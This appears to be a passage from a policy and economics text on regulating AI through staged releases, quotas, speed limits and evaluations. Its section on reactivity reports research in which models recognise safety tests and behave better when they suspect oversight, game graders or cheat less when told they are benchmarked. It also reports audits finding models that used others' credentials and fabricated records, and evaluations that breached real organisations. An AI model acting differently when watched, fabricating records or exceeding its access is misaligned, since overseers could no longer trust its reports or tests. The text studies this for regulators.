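*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, centers its model on such trials, which it calls beta tests after the software industry's practice of releasing a product to a limited group first. The chance that a test produces information is (*m*/*κ*)^α, where *m* is the number of testers, *κ* is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α is below 1. Each additional tester therefore raises that chance by less than the one before. If α is one half and *κ* is the whole population, testing on 1% of people produces information 10% of the time, and testing on 25% does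 so half the time.

In this model, the right size for a test depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from information to the expected harm from exposing one more person today. Developers and the regulator calculate this ratio differently because developers bear only part of the harm to other people and tend to be more optimistic. A developer that is worried enough to test will therefore test on too many people. A developer that bears none of the harm to others won't test at all if people are willing to pay for the product.

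Economists usually recommend a tax or a liability payment equal to the harm, so that the developer takes the harm into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can fail when beliefs differ. A developer that is sure its system is safe expects to pay almost nothing, so liability barely affects its decision. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more in advance, but they would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

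Their solution is a two-stage approval process:

1. The regulator either allows an immediate release or requires a test on a limited number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to allow a wider release or withdraw the system.

The regulator sets the size of the test itself, so it does not have to know what the developer really believes, but it does need sound beliefs of its own. Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by society's beliefs and assume that the regulator shares them. A regulator that was too pessimistic would block good systems with the same procedure. They also assume that the regulator can reverse the first release.

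Some developers already restrict releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026. They describe the project as a way to learn about risks before a wider release, and say that when they first presented their work, people often thought it implausible that a company would do this. The example shows that limited releases are practical, but companies might still choose the wrong size of test or keep offering a profitable model after bad results.

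Governments have more experience with *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies test products under supervision and within set limits. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for finance in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving cars, and Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. To judge whether sandboxes reveal harms in time, researchers would need to compare what regulators found in each one with what happened after release, because the popularity of sandboxes is not evidence that they do.

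### Quotas when the firm knows more

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the results of a test are public. In practice, a developer may learn things about its system that the regulator never sees. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do if it does not know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn.

They look for a *robust* policy, the one with the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn. This is the maximin standard from earlier, applied to the firm's learning instead of the probability of harm. The robust policy is a fixed fee for taking part, no additional tax as development proceeds, and a hard quota on how far the firm may go.

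For example, suppose a firm gains 100 if its systems are benign but bears only 100 of the 300 loss if they are harmful. The firm will want to continue if it puts the chance of harm below 0.5, but the regulator would want it to stop above 0.25. If the firm stops voluntarily, it must believe the chance is at least 0.5, so the regulator would agree with it. If the firm continues, it may put the chance at 0.1 or 0.4, and the regulator cannot tell which.

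Because there is no further tax below the quota, the firm is free to react to bad news. Once it reaches the quota, it must stop even if it has become more optimistic. This protects the public from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where the firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would not be.

They show that when harms are rare and extreme, a steadily rising tax without a quota can make the expected outcome arbitrarily bad for the regulator, because each stretch of development without a disaster can leave the firm just hopeful enough to continue.

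The disadvantage of a quota is that it also stops a firm with excellent evidence of safety, since the regulator can't distinguish strong optimism from weak. The regulator can remedy this by learning too. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the quota should then change with the regulator's own beliefs, which is another argument for building government expertise.

### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. It can learn from both scaling and the passage of time, and the two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after enough people have used a product for long enough. A month with a million users may therefore reveal different things than two years with a thousand.

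The best policy in this model is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date. The firm may go more slowly than the cap but not faster. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. For example, under Gans's assumptions for the irreversible case, with a 0.2 chance of harm, the regulator would allow 69% adoption in the first period and 100% in the second if no harm appeared.

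The policy is robust in a broader sense than the earlier quota, because it gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately learns and however much more risk it accepts than society would. A firm that stays below the limit has presumably seen bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, its caution is also good for the public.

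The speed limit is also *time-consistent*, meaning that whatever the firm has done so far, the regulator could not switch to a different rule that would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Without this property, a firm might ignore an announced rule, expecting the regulator to drop it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both robust and time-consistent.

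However, the proof assumes that the regulator continues to pursue the public interest, so a regulator that gave in to lobbying could still abandon the limit. The results also don't settle disagreements among the regulator's advisers, because the model starts from a single probability of harm that the firm and the regulator share. In Gans's example, an adviser who put that probability at 0.1 would set the limit at 100%, while one who put it at 0.28 would set it at 42%.

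Somebody also has to measure the scale of the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) suggest training compute as one possible measure. A fixed limit on compute could become outdated, like the cost threshold in SB 1047. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

Writing in June 2026, they do say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The second reason is a good argument for learning by doing. The first is weaker than it sounds, since on Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without a disaster would lower the probability of one only from 20% to about 18%.

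### Which harms each kind of learning reveals

Whether people learn about AI by waiting or by doing differs from one harm to another, so a regulator does not have to settle the question for AI as a whole. It helps to ask, as Gans suggests, whether the process under study works the same way in the laboratory as in the world. It usually does for physical products such as medicines and building materials, but often doesn't when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A laboratory can show the technology's direct effect, but not what happens once everyone has adjusted.

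The table applies this test to several harms. The sorting is a judgement, and better test methods could change it.

| Harm | What people can learn before wide use | What they can learn only from wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making weapons or attacking computers | What a model can do, from expert testers | How many criminals use it, and how well defenders respond |
| Errors in a narrow task, such as reading medical scans | The usual error rate, from past cases and a small trial | Very rare errors, and the effects of staff coming to rely on the system |
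| Students losing skills | Effects on individual students, from a long trial | How teachers, exams and employers adapt |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | How convincing the fakes are | Whether people stop trusting genuine material |
| Job losses and political polarisation | Early hints from a few firms or towns | Most of the effect, which depends on how many people use the systems |

The case for delay is strongest for the harms in the first row. Expert testers can measure a model's dangerous abilities before its release, and publishing the weights is irreversible. The regulator therefore gains a lot by waiting for the test results, even though they can't show how often criminals would use the model.

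Job losses are closer to Gans's case. A year of laboratory work would reveal little about them. They build up gradually, so a government has some time to respond, and it can compensate people who lose their jobs, though this is only a partial remedy. Delay is therefore harder to justify, unless the government uses the time to prepare that compensation.

Both kinds of harm can come from the same model. A regulator could therefore require tests for dangerous abilities before release, limit the number of users at first, and watch the labour market as more people use the model. A single decision to permit or restrict the model would treat both harms the same way, although they call for different responses.

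The hardest cases are harms that only wide use can reveal and that nobody can reverse afterwards. A lasting loss of trust in genuine recordings might be one, since a trial large enough to reveal it might also cause it. In Gans's model, a regulator in this position should adopt the technology partially if the probability of harm is moderate and not at all if it is high. The regulator has to estimate that probability before it has good evidence, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

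Some regulators can learn by waiting while others learn by deploying. If a large country permits a system, a smaller one can watch what happens. The same applies to hospitals or schools within one country. Waiting is attractive to each country, but if they all wait, there is no deployment to learn from. The results may also transfer poorly between countries with different schools, labour laws or media.

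### What the models leave out

All of these models treat AI as one technology that is either harmful or not, but developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. If early systems are too weak to cause a disaster, several years without one are no evidence that later systems are safe. The probability in Acemoglu and Lensman's example should then stay at 20% until the systems are capable enough for their good behaviour to be informative. A limited release has a similar weakness, since a developer may replace a version just as testing finishes.

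Harm can also appear later than the models allow. Gans assumes that full adoption reveals everything by the end of the first period. If students instead lose skills over five years and the first period lasts one, the regulator would learn almost nothing from seeing no harm after a year, but might take it as permission to expand. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, short-run and long-run effects can differ, so some uncertainty remains after a test. A regulator could keep some schools or offices without the system for longer, to compare with the others.

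Evidence from deployment is also harder to interpret than in Gans's model, where a signal of harm is conclusive. When young workers struggle to find jobs after companies adopt AI, economists may disagree for years about whether AI, interest rates or something else is responsible. Wide use produces plenty of data but often leaves no comparison group. A regulator could learn more about cause and effect from a small trial that assigned the systems to firms at random than from a national release, though the trial would miss effects that appear only at scale.

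Early deployment may itself create the danger, because a release that helps a regulator discover misuse may also help criminals discover new methods. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that early adoption could increase risk, but leave this for later work. They also assume that society cares only about average outcomes. People who worry more about catastrophes would adopt more slowly.

Finally, the models add up gains and losses without accounting for who receives them. Users can agree to take part in a beta test, but the victims of a deepfake made with the same system have no such choice. A trial can therefore benefit society overall and still impose an unfair risk on people outside it. A regulator can reduce this unfairness by choosing trials whose harms would fall mainly on volunteers, and by arranging before the trial begins to compensate other people who are harmed.

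## When research changes the systems it studies

In the worked example, the study catches 80% of harmful systems whether or not anyone knows about it. Studies of AI often lack this property. *Reactivity* is a change in a system, or in the people who build it, caused by its being studied. It breaks a premise of Good's theorem, so even a free study can leave a regulator worse off. Reactivity can arise by four routes:

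- The AI system behaves differently during a test from how it behaves in use.
- Developers train their systems towards a published test.
- The findings of a study, or the tools built for it, help developers make their systems more capable.
- The test itself causes harm.

This problem differs from ordinary measurement error. A scanner misses some tumours, but tumours don't change because a hospital has bought a scanner, so doctors can scan again to reduce the error, and last year's error rate is a good guide to this year's. When developers learn from each test, repeating it can make the results less accurate, and an error rate measured on old systems may be wrong for new ones. Through the third and fourth routes, a study can do damage even if its answer is correct.

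### What lost detection costs

Suppose harmful systems start to behave well during testing, so the study flags fewer of them. It still wrongly flags 20% of benign systems, and the prior probability that a system is harmful is still 0.3. The regulator permits every system that the study clears.

| Share of harmful systems flagged | Chance of harm after a clear result | Expected value before costs |
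|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.097 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.211 | 11 |
| 38% | 0.25 | about 0 |
| 35% | 0.258 | −2.5 |

At 50%, the study is barely worth commissioning, since the delay and the fee reduce the 11 to 4.9. Below about 38%, a result that clears the systems no longer justifies permitting them. A regulator that knew this would ignore the study, so the study's EVSI would be 0. A regulator that still believed the rate was 80% would keep permitting whatever the study cleared. At a true rate of 35%, it would lose 2.5 on average, or 7.25 after the delay and the fee.

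Reactivity can also make systems look worse than they are. If the study still caught 80% of harmful systems but wrongly flagged 50% of benign ones, its value would fall from 38 to 17, because the regulator would keep useful systems off the market. The regulator therefore needs to know both the direction and the size of a test's bias.

### Can models recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from 13 safety and capability tests and others from real use, and asking which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and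 Google scored highest in its family.

These scores are closer to an upper bound than to a measure of what models do unprompted, because the researchers asked the question directly. They also depend on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. In one experiment, the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation.

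A model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions contained no sign of test awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

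Models can become more aware that they are being tested without anyone training them to. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, later found that the share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training on capabilities, before any safety training. That part of the training included no alignment tests.

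Safety training did not reliably remove the model's habit of reasoning about grading or oversight. In one test, researchers tell the model that a high score will block its release. Between the end of that part of the training and the released version of o3, the share of runs with such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which gives the model a reason to falsify records, the share with such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had just stopped writing that reasoning down.

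### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A regulator therefore can't infer from a recognition score of 0.89 whether its study catches 80% of harmful systems or 50%.

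In some experiments, models behaved better when they suspected they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues, who gave ten models a rule and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. The difference in compliance, averaged over 32 values that the rules asked the models to set aside, ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

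A newer model can change its behaviour much more than its predecessor when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. A test with this label would have missed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating on this task. The comparison is based on one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

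OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respected warnings it came across while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

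This seems to have happened because models often misjudged what the test was for. According to Infobae, they respected the warnings in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly. When they thought the test was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions hidden in the task, they respected the warnings in only 22.8%. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, but the experiment is good evidence that a model's guess about the purpose matters. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that tests may also exaggerate danger because models misbehave when they infer that researchers hope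 to see it.

Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning have given conflicting results about whether thoughts of being tested change its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what training taught them about tests, even when they never mention a test. If so, editing the written reasoning would miss part of the effect.

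Developers could help by publishing how much, and in which direction, awareness of being tested changes each model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not doing so. Anthropic reported that this awareness shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed outside a test. A regulator would need that estimate to correct the results.

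### Training towards the test

The second route is through developers. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data by accident, which researchers call *contamination*, or a developer can train its systems on similar questions until their scores rise by more than the systems improve. A February 2026 OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also found faulty test cases, which reject correct solutions, in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. The contamination is reactivity, but the faulty test cases are ordinary error and would exist even if no developer had heard of the test. Because contamination raises scores and faulty test cases lower them, a plausible overall score could hide both.

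Models can also learn a general habit of trying to satisfy a grader. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs of Kimi K3, which scores about as well as GPT-5.6 and Mythos on public coding tests. On LatchBio's biology tests, it performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6, and it often referred to a "grader" even when there was none. Coding and biology require different skills, so the lower biology scores don't prove that its developer trained it for the coding tests.

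Rules can have the same effect on companies. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that developers learn to design products around regulatory categories, for example by splitting a high-risk system into modules that each fall below a threshold. The paper gives no data on how often this happens, but the incentive is clear enough that anyone writing a threshold should expect it.

Training towards a test benefits the public when it removes the fault the test was designed to detect. OpenAI says that it turned incidents from internal use of its long-running models into tests, and that improving the models' performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is the company's own account, but it describes what a regulator would hope for.

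In the worked example, suppose that publishing the test leads developers to repair half of the harmful systems, which lowers the chance of harm from 0.3 to 0.15. The remaining harmful systems are harder to detect, and the test catches only 50% of them. Permitting the cleared systems is now worth 0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 150 = 45.5, up from 38. But EVSI is only 5.5, because permitting everything without a test would be worth 40 at this lower chance of harm. An analyst who looked only at EVSI might recommend dropping the test, even though publishing it made the systems safer.

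### Findings that speed up capabilities, and tests that do harm

Safety research can help developers build more capable systems. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a precise test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. If a study's findings raised the loss from harmful systems from 300 to 400 without increasing the benefits, the study's value in the worked example would fall from 38 to 32. The fall could be larger in practice, because a regulator can restrict only the systems in its own jurisdiction, while developers elsewhere can read the same paper. The size of this effect matters most to funders choosing among research programmes.

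Tests have also caused harm directly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber-security evaluations. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had reached real organisations' systems during an evaluation. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part.

This harm should be subtracted from the value of a study. In the worked example, the study's net value before this harm is subtracted is 29.2, and 30% of the systems are harmful. The study is therefore worth running as long as testing a harmful system causes an average loss of less than 29.2 / 0.3, or about 97. That margin looks generous, at almost a third of the loss from full deployment. A regulator that estimates the testing loss from past tests may still underestimate it if the next generation of models can do more damage in the same test.

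The first and fourth routes also work against each other. Researchers make tests more realistic so that models won't recognise them. One way is to connect a test to real software and networks, but this also gives a model more ways to affect people outside the test.

### Performative prediction

Economists and sociologists have long known that forecasts can change what they forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

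In their framework, θ stands for a predictive model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on its predictions. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss from using settings θ on case Z, the *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The best settings have the lowest performative risk. A *stable point* is instead a choice of settings that is best for the cases it produces, so retraining the model on newly collected data would not change the settings.

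One of their examples is a biased coin that becomes more likely to land heads when people predict heads. In one version, the chance of heads would be 70% if predictions had no effect. A forecaster who starts at 70% sees heads 74% of the time, raises the forecast to 74%, then sees 74.8%, and settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance. But a forecast of 83% gives the lowest average squared error. It raises the true chance of heads only to 77%, but makes the coin easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded for low error would therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

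Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and if small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in the cases. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. It can also settle at a bad point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining leads to the settings with the highest performative risk.

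A regulator that updates its rules from recent data does something similar to retraining. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.3 when the regulator doesn't test systems and 0.1 when it does, because developers fix faults they expect the test to catch. The study's accuracy and costs are unchanged.

| Policy that produced the data | Observed chance of harm | Value of permitting without a test | Value of studying first | Apparent best policy |
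|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.3 | −20 | 29.2 | Study first |
| Study first | 0.1 | 60 | 54.4 | Permit without a test |

After a good year with the test, the regulator seems, from its recent data, to be able to gain 5.6 by dropping it. If it did, the chance of harm would return to 0.3, and the regulator would get −20 instead of 60. It would then bring the test back, and the cycle would start again. No policy here is stable, but studying first is the best because it yields 54.4 every time. The regulator can see this only if it asks what the chance of harm would be without the test, which it can't learn from its recent data.

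*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, argues that performative prediction is more than a new name for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Performative prediction also gives conditions under which repeated updating settles down, and a way to compare where it settles with the best available outcome.

### Dual control

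The regulator in that example would learn more by dropping the test for a while in a few places, but this might let harmful systems through. Engineers call this kind of trade-off *dual control*, a term from the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum's work in the early 1960s. In a dual control problem, an action both steers a system and tests how it responds. A driver who touches the brakes on an icy road slows the car slightly and also finds out how much grip the tyres have. Braking harder would reveal more but might cause a skid.

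Deploying the systems for one period at an expected loss, in order to learn whether they were benign, was a dual control decision. A regulator that chose the best action for each period separately would never have deployed them, and so would never have found out.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, make a related distinction between learning and steering. A platform's predictions can become more accurate because it has learned about its users or because it has pushed them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Similarly, fewer systems may fail a test because developers have made them safer or because developers have learned what the test checks for, and the pass rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

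### Unpublished tests

Keeping test questions secret is the simplest protection against training towards them. But developers learn something from each result, so the secrecy wears off, and most of the cost of a secret test comes from building its replacements. Suppose the test catches 80% of harmful systems when it is new, and 10 percentage points fewer each time the regulator uses it. Before costs, its first five uses are worth 38, 29, 20, 11 and 2. If a new test costs 15 to build, the regulator does best by replacing it after every second use, for an average net value of 26 per decision. If a new test costs 40, the regulator does best by replacing it after every third use, and the average falls to 15.7.

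Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking a test, so an error like the faulty cases in SWE-bench Verified could survive for longer. Developers can't use secret questions to repair their systems either, which would have prevented the gain from 38 to 45.5 described above. A regulator could reduce this loss to developers by publishing the kinds of fault it looks for and releasing old questions once it stops using them.

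Keeping a test unpublished helps much less against evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test it has never seen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that this awareness can lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that newer models can recognise that a setting is artificial even if it looked realistic to older ones, and that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can expose even simulations built from real conversations. Tests therefore also need repeated work to stay realistic.

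### Several independent measures

A second test helps only if it misses harmful systems for different reasons than the first. Suppose each of two tests catches 50% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 20% of benign ones, and the regulator permits only systems that pass both. If their errors are independent, the pair is worth 70 × 0.64 − 90 × 0.25 = 22.3 before costs, about twice the 11 from one test. If harmful systems pass both tests because they recognise both, the second test catches no more of them but still flags more benign systems, so the pair is worth 70 × 0.64 − 90 × 0.5 = −0.2, less than one test.

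OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits in which AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that the audits found models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks and fabricated records without telling the user. OpenAI combines these methods because they have different weaknesses, but AI auditors may share blind spots with the models they audit. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that using AI to evaluate other AI could create new feedback loops.

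Examining a model's internal activity would be a more independent check than a second set of questions. It requires access to the model, so outside researchers usually can't do it for commercial models unless the developer cooperates. Altering the activity too strongly can also break the model, and in Heidari and colleagues' experiments one model sometimes returned empty answers. A simpler measure, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend, is to report how easily models recognise each safety test alongside its results. A regulator could then see that a test is weak, but would not know how to correct its results.

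### Staggered release with comparison groups

A regulator can avoid much of the artificiality of a test by running a trial in real use. Half the firms that want the systems, chosen at random, get them later and serve as a comparison group until then. The comparison works only if the systems don't also affect the firms that are waiting.

In the worked example, suppose the trial covers a tenth of the period in which the systems produce their benefits and harms. If the systems are benign, keeping them from half of the firms causes a loss of 5. If they are harmful, giving them to the other half causes a loss of 15. At a 0.3 chance of harm, the expected loss is 3.5 from delayed benefits and 4.5 from harm. A smaller first group would reduce the harm but delay the benefits for more firms and make rare problems harder to detect.

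Models can suspect a test even in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. Hsu and Arnesen selected real cases that resembled a safety test, and Infobae reports that models voiced awareness of being tested in between 4.6% and 23.5% of them. The models and methods differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but suspicion may be most common in the situations that safety researchers want to observe.

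People also react to being studied. Staff who know that their firm is in a trial may check the system's work more carefully than they will a year later, which makes the system look safer. The regulator could keep measuring a few firms after the trial ends, but this would lengthen the study and intrude more on the firms' work.

### Restricted publication

Researchers who worry that publishing their results will speed up capabilities or teach people to defeat a test can share them with a limited group instead. But then fewer people can find mistakes or build on the work, and smaller developers and other governments may lack protection that the largest companies have. Restricting publication also gives members of the group an advantage over their competitors, so a company should not be the only judge of which of its findings are too dangerous to share.

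Companies may also challenge a regulator's restriction in court if they can't examine the evidence behind it. The regulator can publish its error rates, conclusions and planned response to each result, while withholding the questions and any method that would help someone cause harm. Independent reviewers with access to the full study could check the withheld parts, though the regulator would have to pay them and trust them to keep the material secret.

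## Funding safety research in stages

A funder of AI safety research usually has several programmes to choose from, and any of them may fail. It can pay for a pilot of each before committing to a main phase. A single pilot is worth running if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds its price. With several programmes, the funder must also decide which pilot to run first and when to stop.

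### Which pilot to run first

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved this problem for a searcher called Pandora, who faces closed boxes with unknown rewards. She pays a fee to open each box, may stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward she finds. For the funder, each box is a research programme and the fee is the cost of its pilot.

Weitzman gives every box an index *z*, the value at which the cost of opening the box equals the expected gain above *z*:

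*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

Here *c* is the cost of the pilot, *X* is what the programme turns out to be worth, and E means the average over the possible values of *X*. A funder gains on average by running the pilot if the alternative it already has is worth less than *z*, and loses if that alternative is worth more. The best policy is to keep running the untried pilot with the highest index until the best result so far is worth more than every remaining index.

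Suppose a funder is considering a steady programme and a long shot. The figures are illustrative, and the values in the table are net of the main phase's cost. A programme whose pilot fails is worth 0.

| Programme | Cost of pilot | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Average gain from this pilot alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| Long shot | 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 8 | 80 |

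When a programme either succeeds or fails, the index is the value of success minus the ratio of the pilot's cost to the chance of success. That gives 20 − 2/0.5 = 16 for the steady programme and 100 − 2/0.1 = 80 for the long shot. The funder should run the long shot first because its index is higher, even though the two pilots have the same average gain.

The reason is that a success with the long shot ends the search, which a tenth of the time saves the funder the 2 it would have spent on the steady programme's pilot. If the funder starts with the steady programme, it will want to try the long shot whatever happens, because even a success worth 20 is below the long shot's index of 80. It finds the same best programme in either order, with an average value of 19. But it spends an average of 3.8 on pilots if it starts with the long shot and 4 if it starts with the steady programme, so the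 two orders are worth 15.2 and 15.0 respectively.

That gain is small, as it is in Weitzman's example, where the better order is worth 56.3 and the worse 55.9. The order matters more when pilots are expensive. If each pilot cost 8, starting with the long shot would be worth 3.8, and starting with the steady programme would be worth 3.0.

The ranking also holds across a fairly wide range of probability estimates. The long shot has the higher index as long as its chance of success is above about 2.4%, so an adviser who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 20% can agree on what to try first.

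The index doesn't depend on how badly a programme fails, because the funder can drop a failing programme. Dropping it doesn't undo harm done by the pilot itself, such as a published finding that helps developers build more dangerous systems, so the expected harm should be included in the pilot's cost, *c*. The long shot would lose its place once *c* rose from 2 to 8.4.

### Where the rule breaks down

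Weitzman warns that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions, and several of them fit safety research badly. Pandora keeps only one reward, but a method for reading a model's internal activity and a method for limiting what the model can do may both be useful. If the values of two programmes add up, the funder in the example should run both pilots, in either order, for a total of 16.

In Weitzman's Pandora problem, the rewards in different boxes are also independent, but safety programmes often share a premise. If three programmes all assume that researchers can recognise deception from a model's internal activity, a failed pilot of one makes the others less likely to succeed. Weitzman thinks a box whose contents are closely related to those of other boxes is probably worth opening earlier, because it also gives information about them, but he found no simple rule for this. Adam (1999),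 in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that an index rule remains optimal for a large class of ways to learn during the search.

A limited budget can also change which project should go first. In Weitzman's example, an organisation can develop two technologies. One is cheaper and quicker to develop and has a higher expected value, but the organisation should try the other first because it might save much more. This holds only if the organisation can afford to try both; if it can afford only one, it should choose the cheaper and more reliable technology. A small foundation with money for one pilot therefore has less reason to back a long shot than a government agency that can pay for ten.

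Pandora must open a box before she can take what is inside, but a funder can skip the pilot and pay for the main phase at once. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that this option can change both the order of search and when to stop. Suppose the long shot has failed and only the steady programme is left. If its main phase costs *M*, going straight to it is worth 10 − 0.5*M*, because the funder has an even chance of gaining 20 or wasting *M*. Running the pilot first is worth 8, so the pilot is worthwhile only when the main phase costs more than 4.

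### Programmes with several stage gates

In Weitzman's model, a pilot reveals a project's full value at once, but most research reveals its value gradually. Funders therefore set *stage gates*, points at which they continue, increase or stop funding based on the results so far.

Adding even one gate can turn a programme's expected value from negative to positive. If the long shot's main phase costs 20, committing to it without a pilot has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8. With a pilot and the right to stop afterwards, the expected value is +8.

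Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out the general rule for a project that pays nothing until every stage is complete. The funder pays as it goes and may stop at any point. Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing the project from here, μ the current estimate of its benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is. The funder should continue as long as

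*C* < E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ μ],

where *Y* is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over the cases in which it is at least μ, and it rises with both μ and σ. A project can therefore deserve more money either because it looks good or because nobody yet knows how good it is.

The table applies the rule to a project that would cost another 10 to finish.

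| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest estimated benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | about 0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

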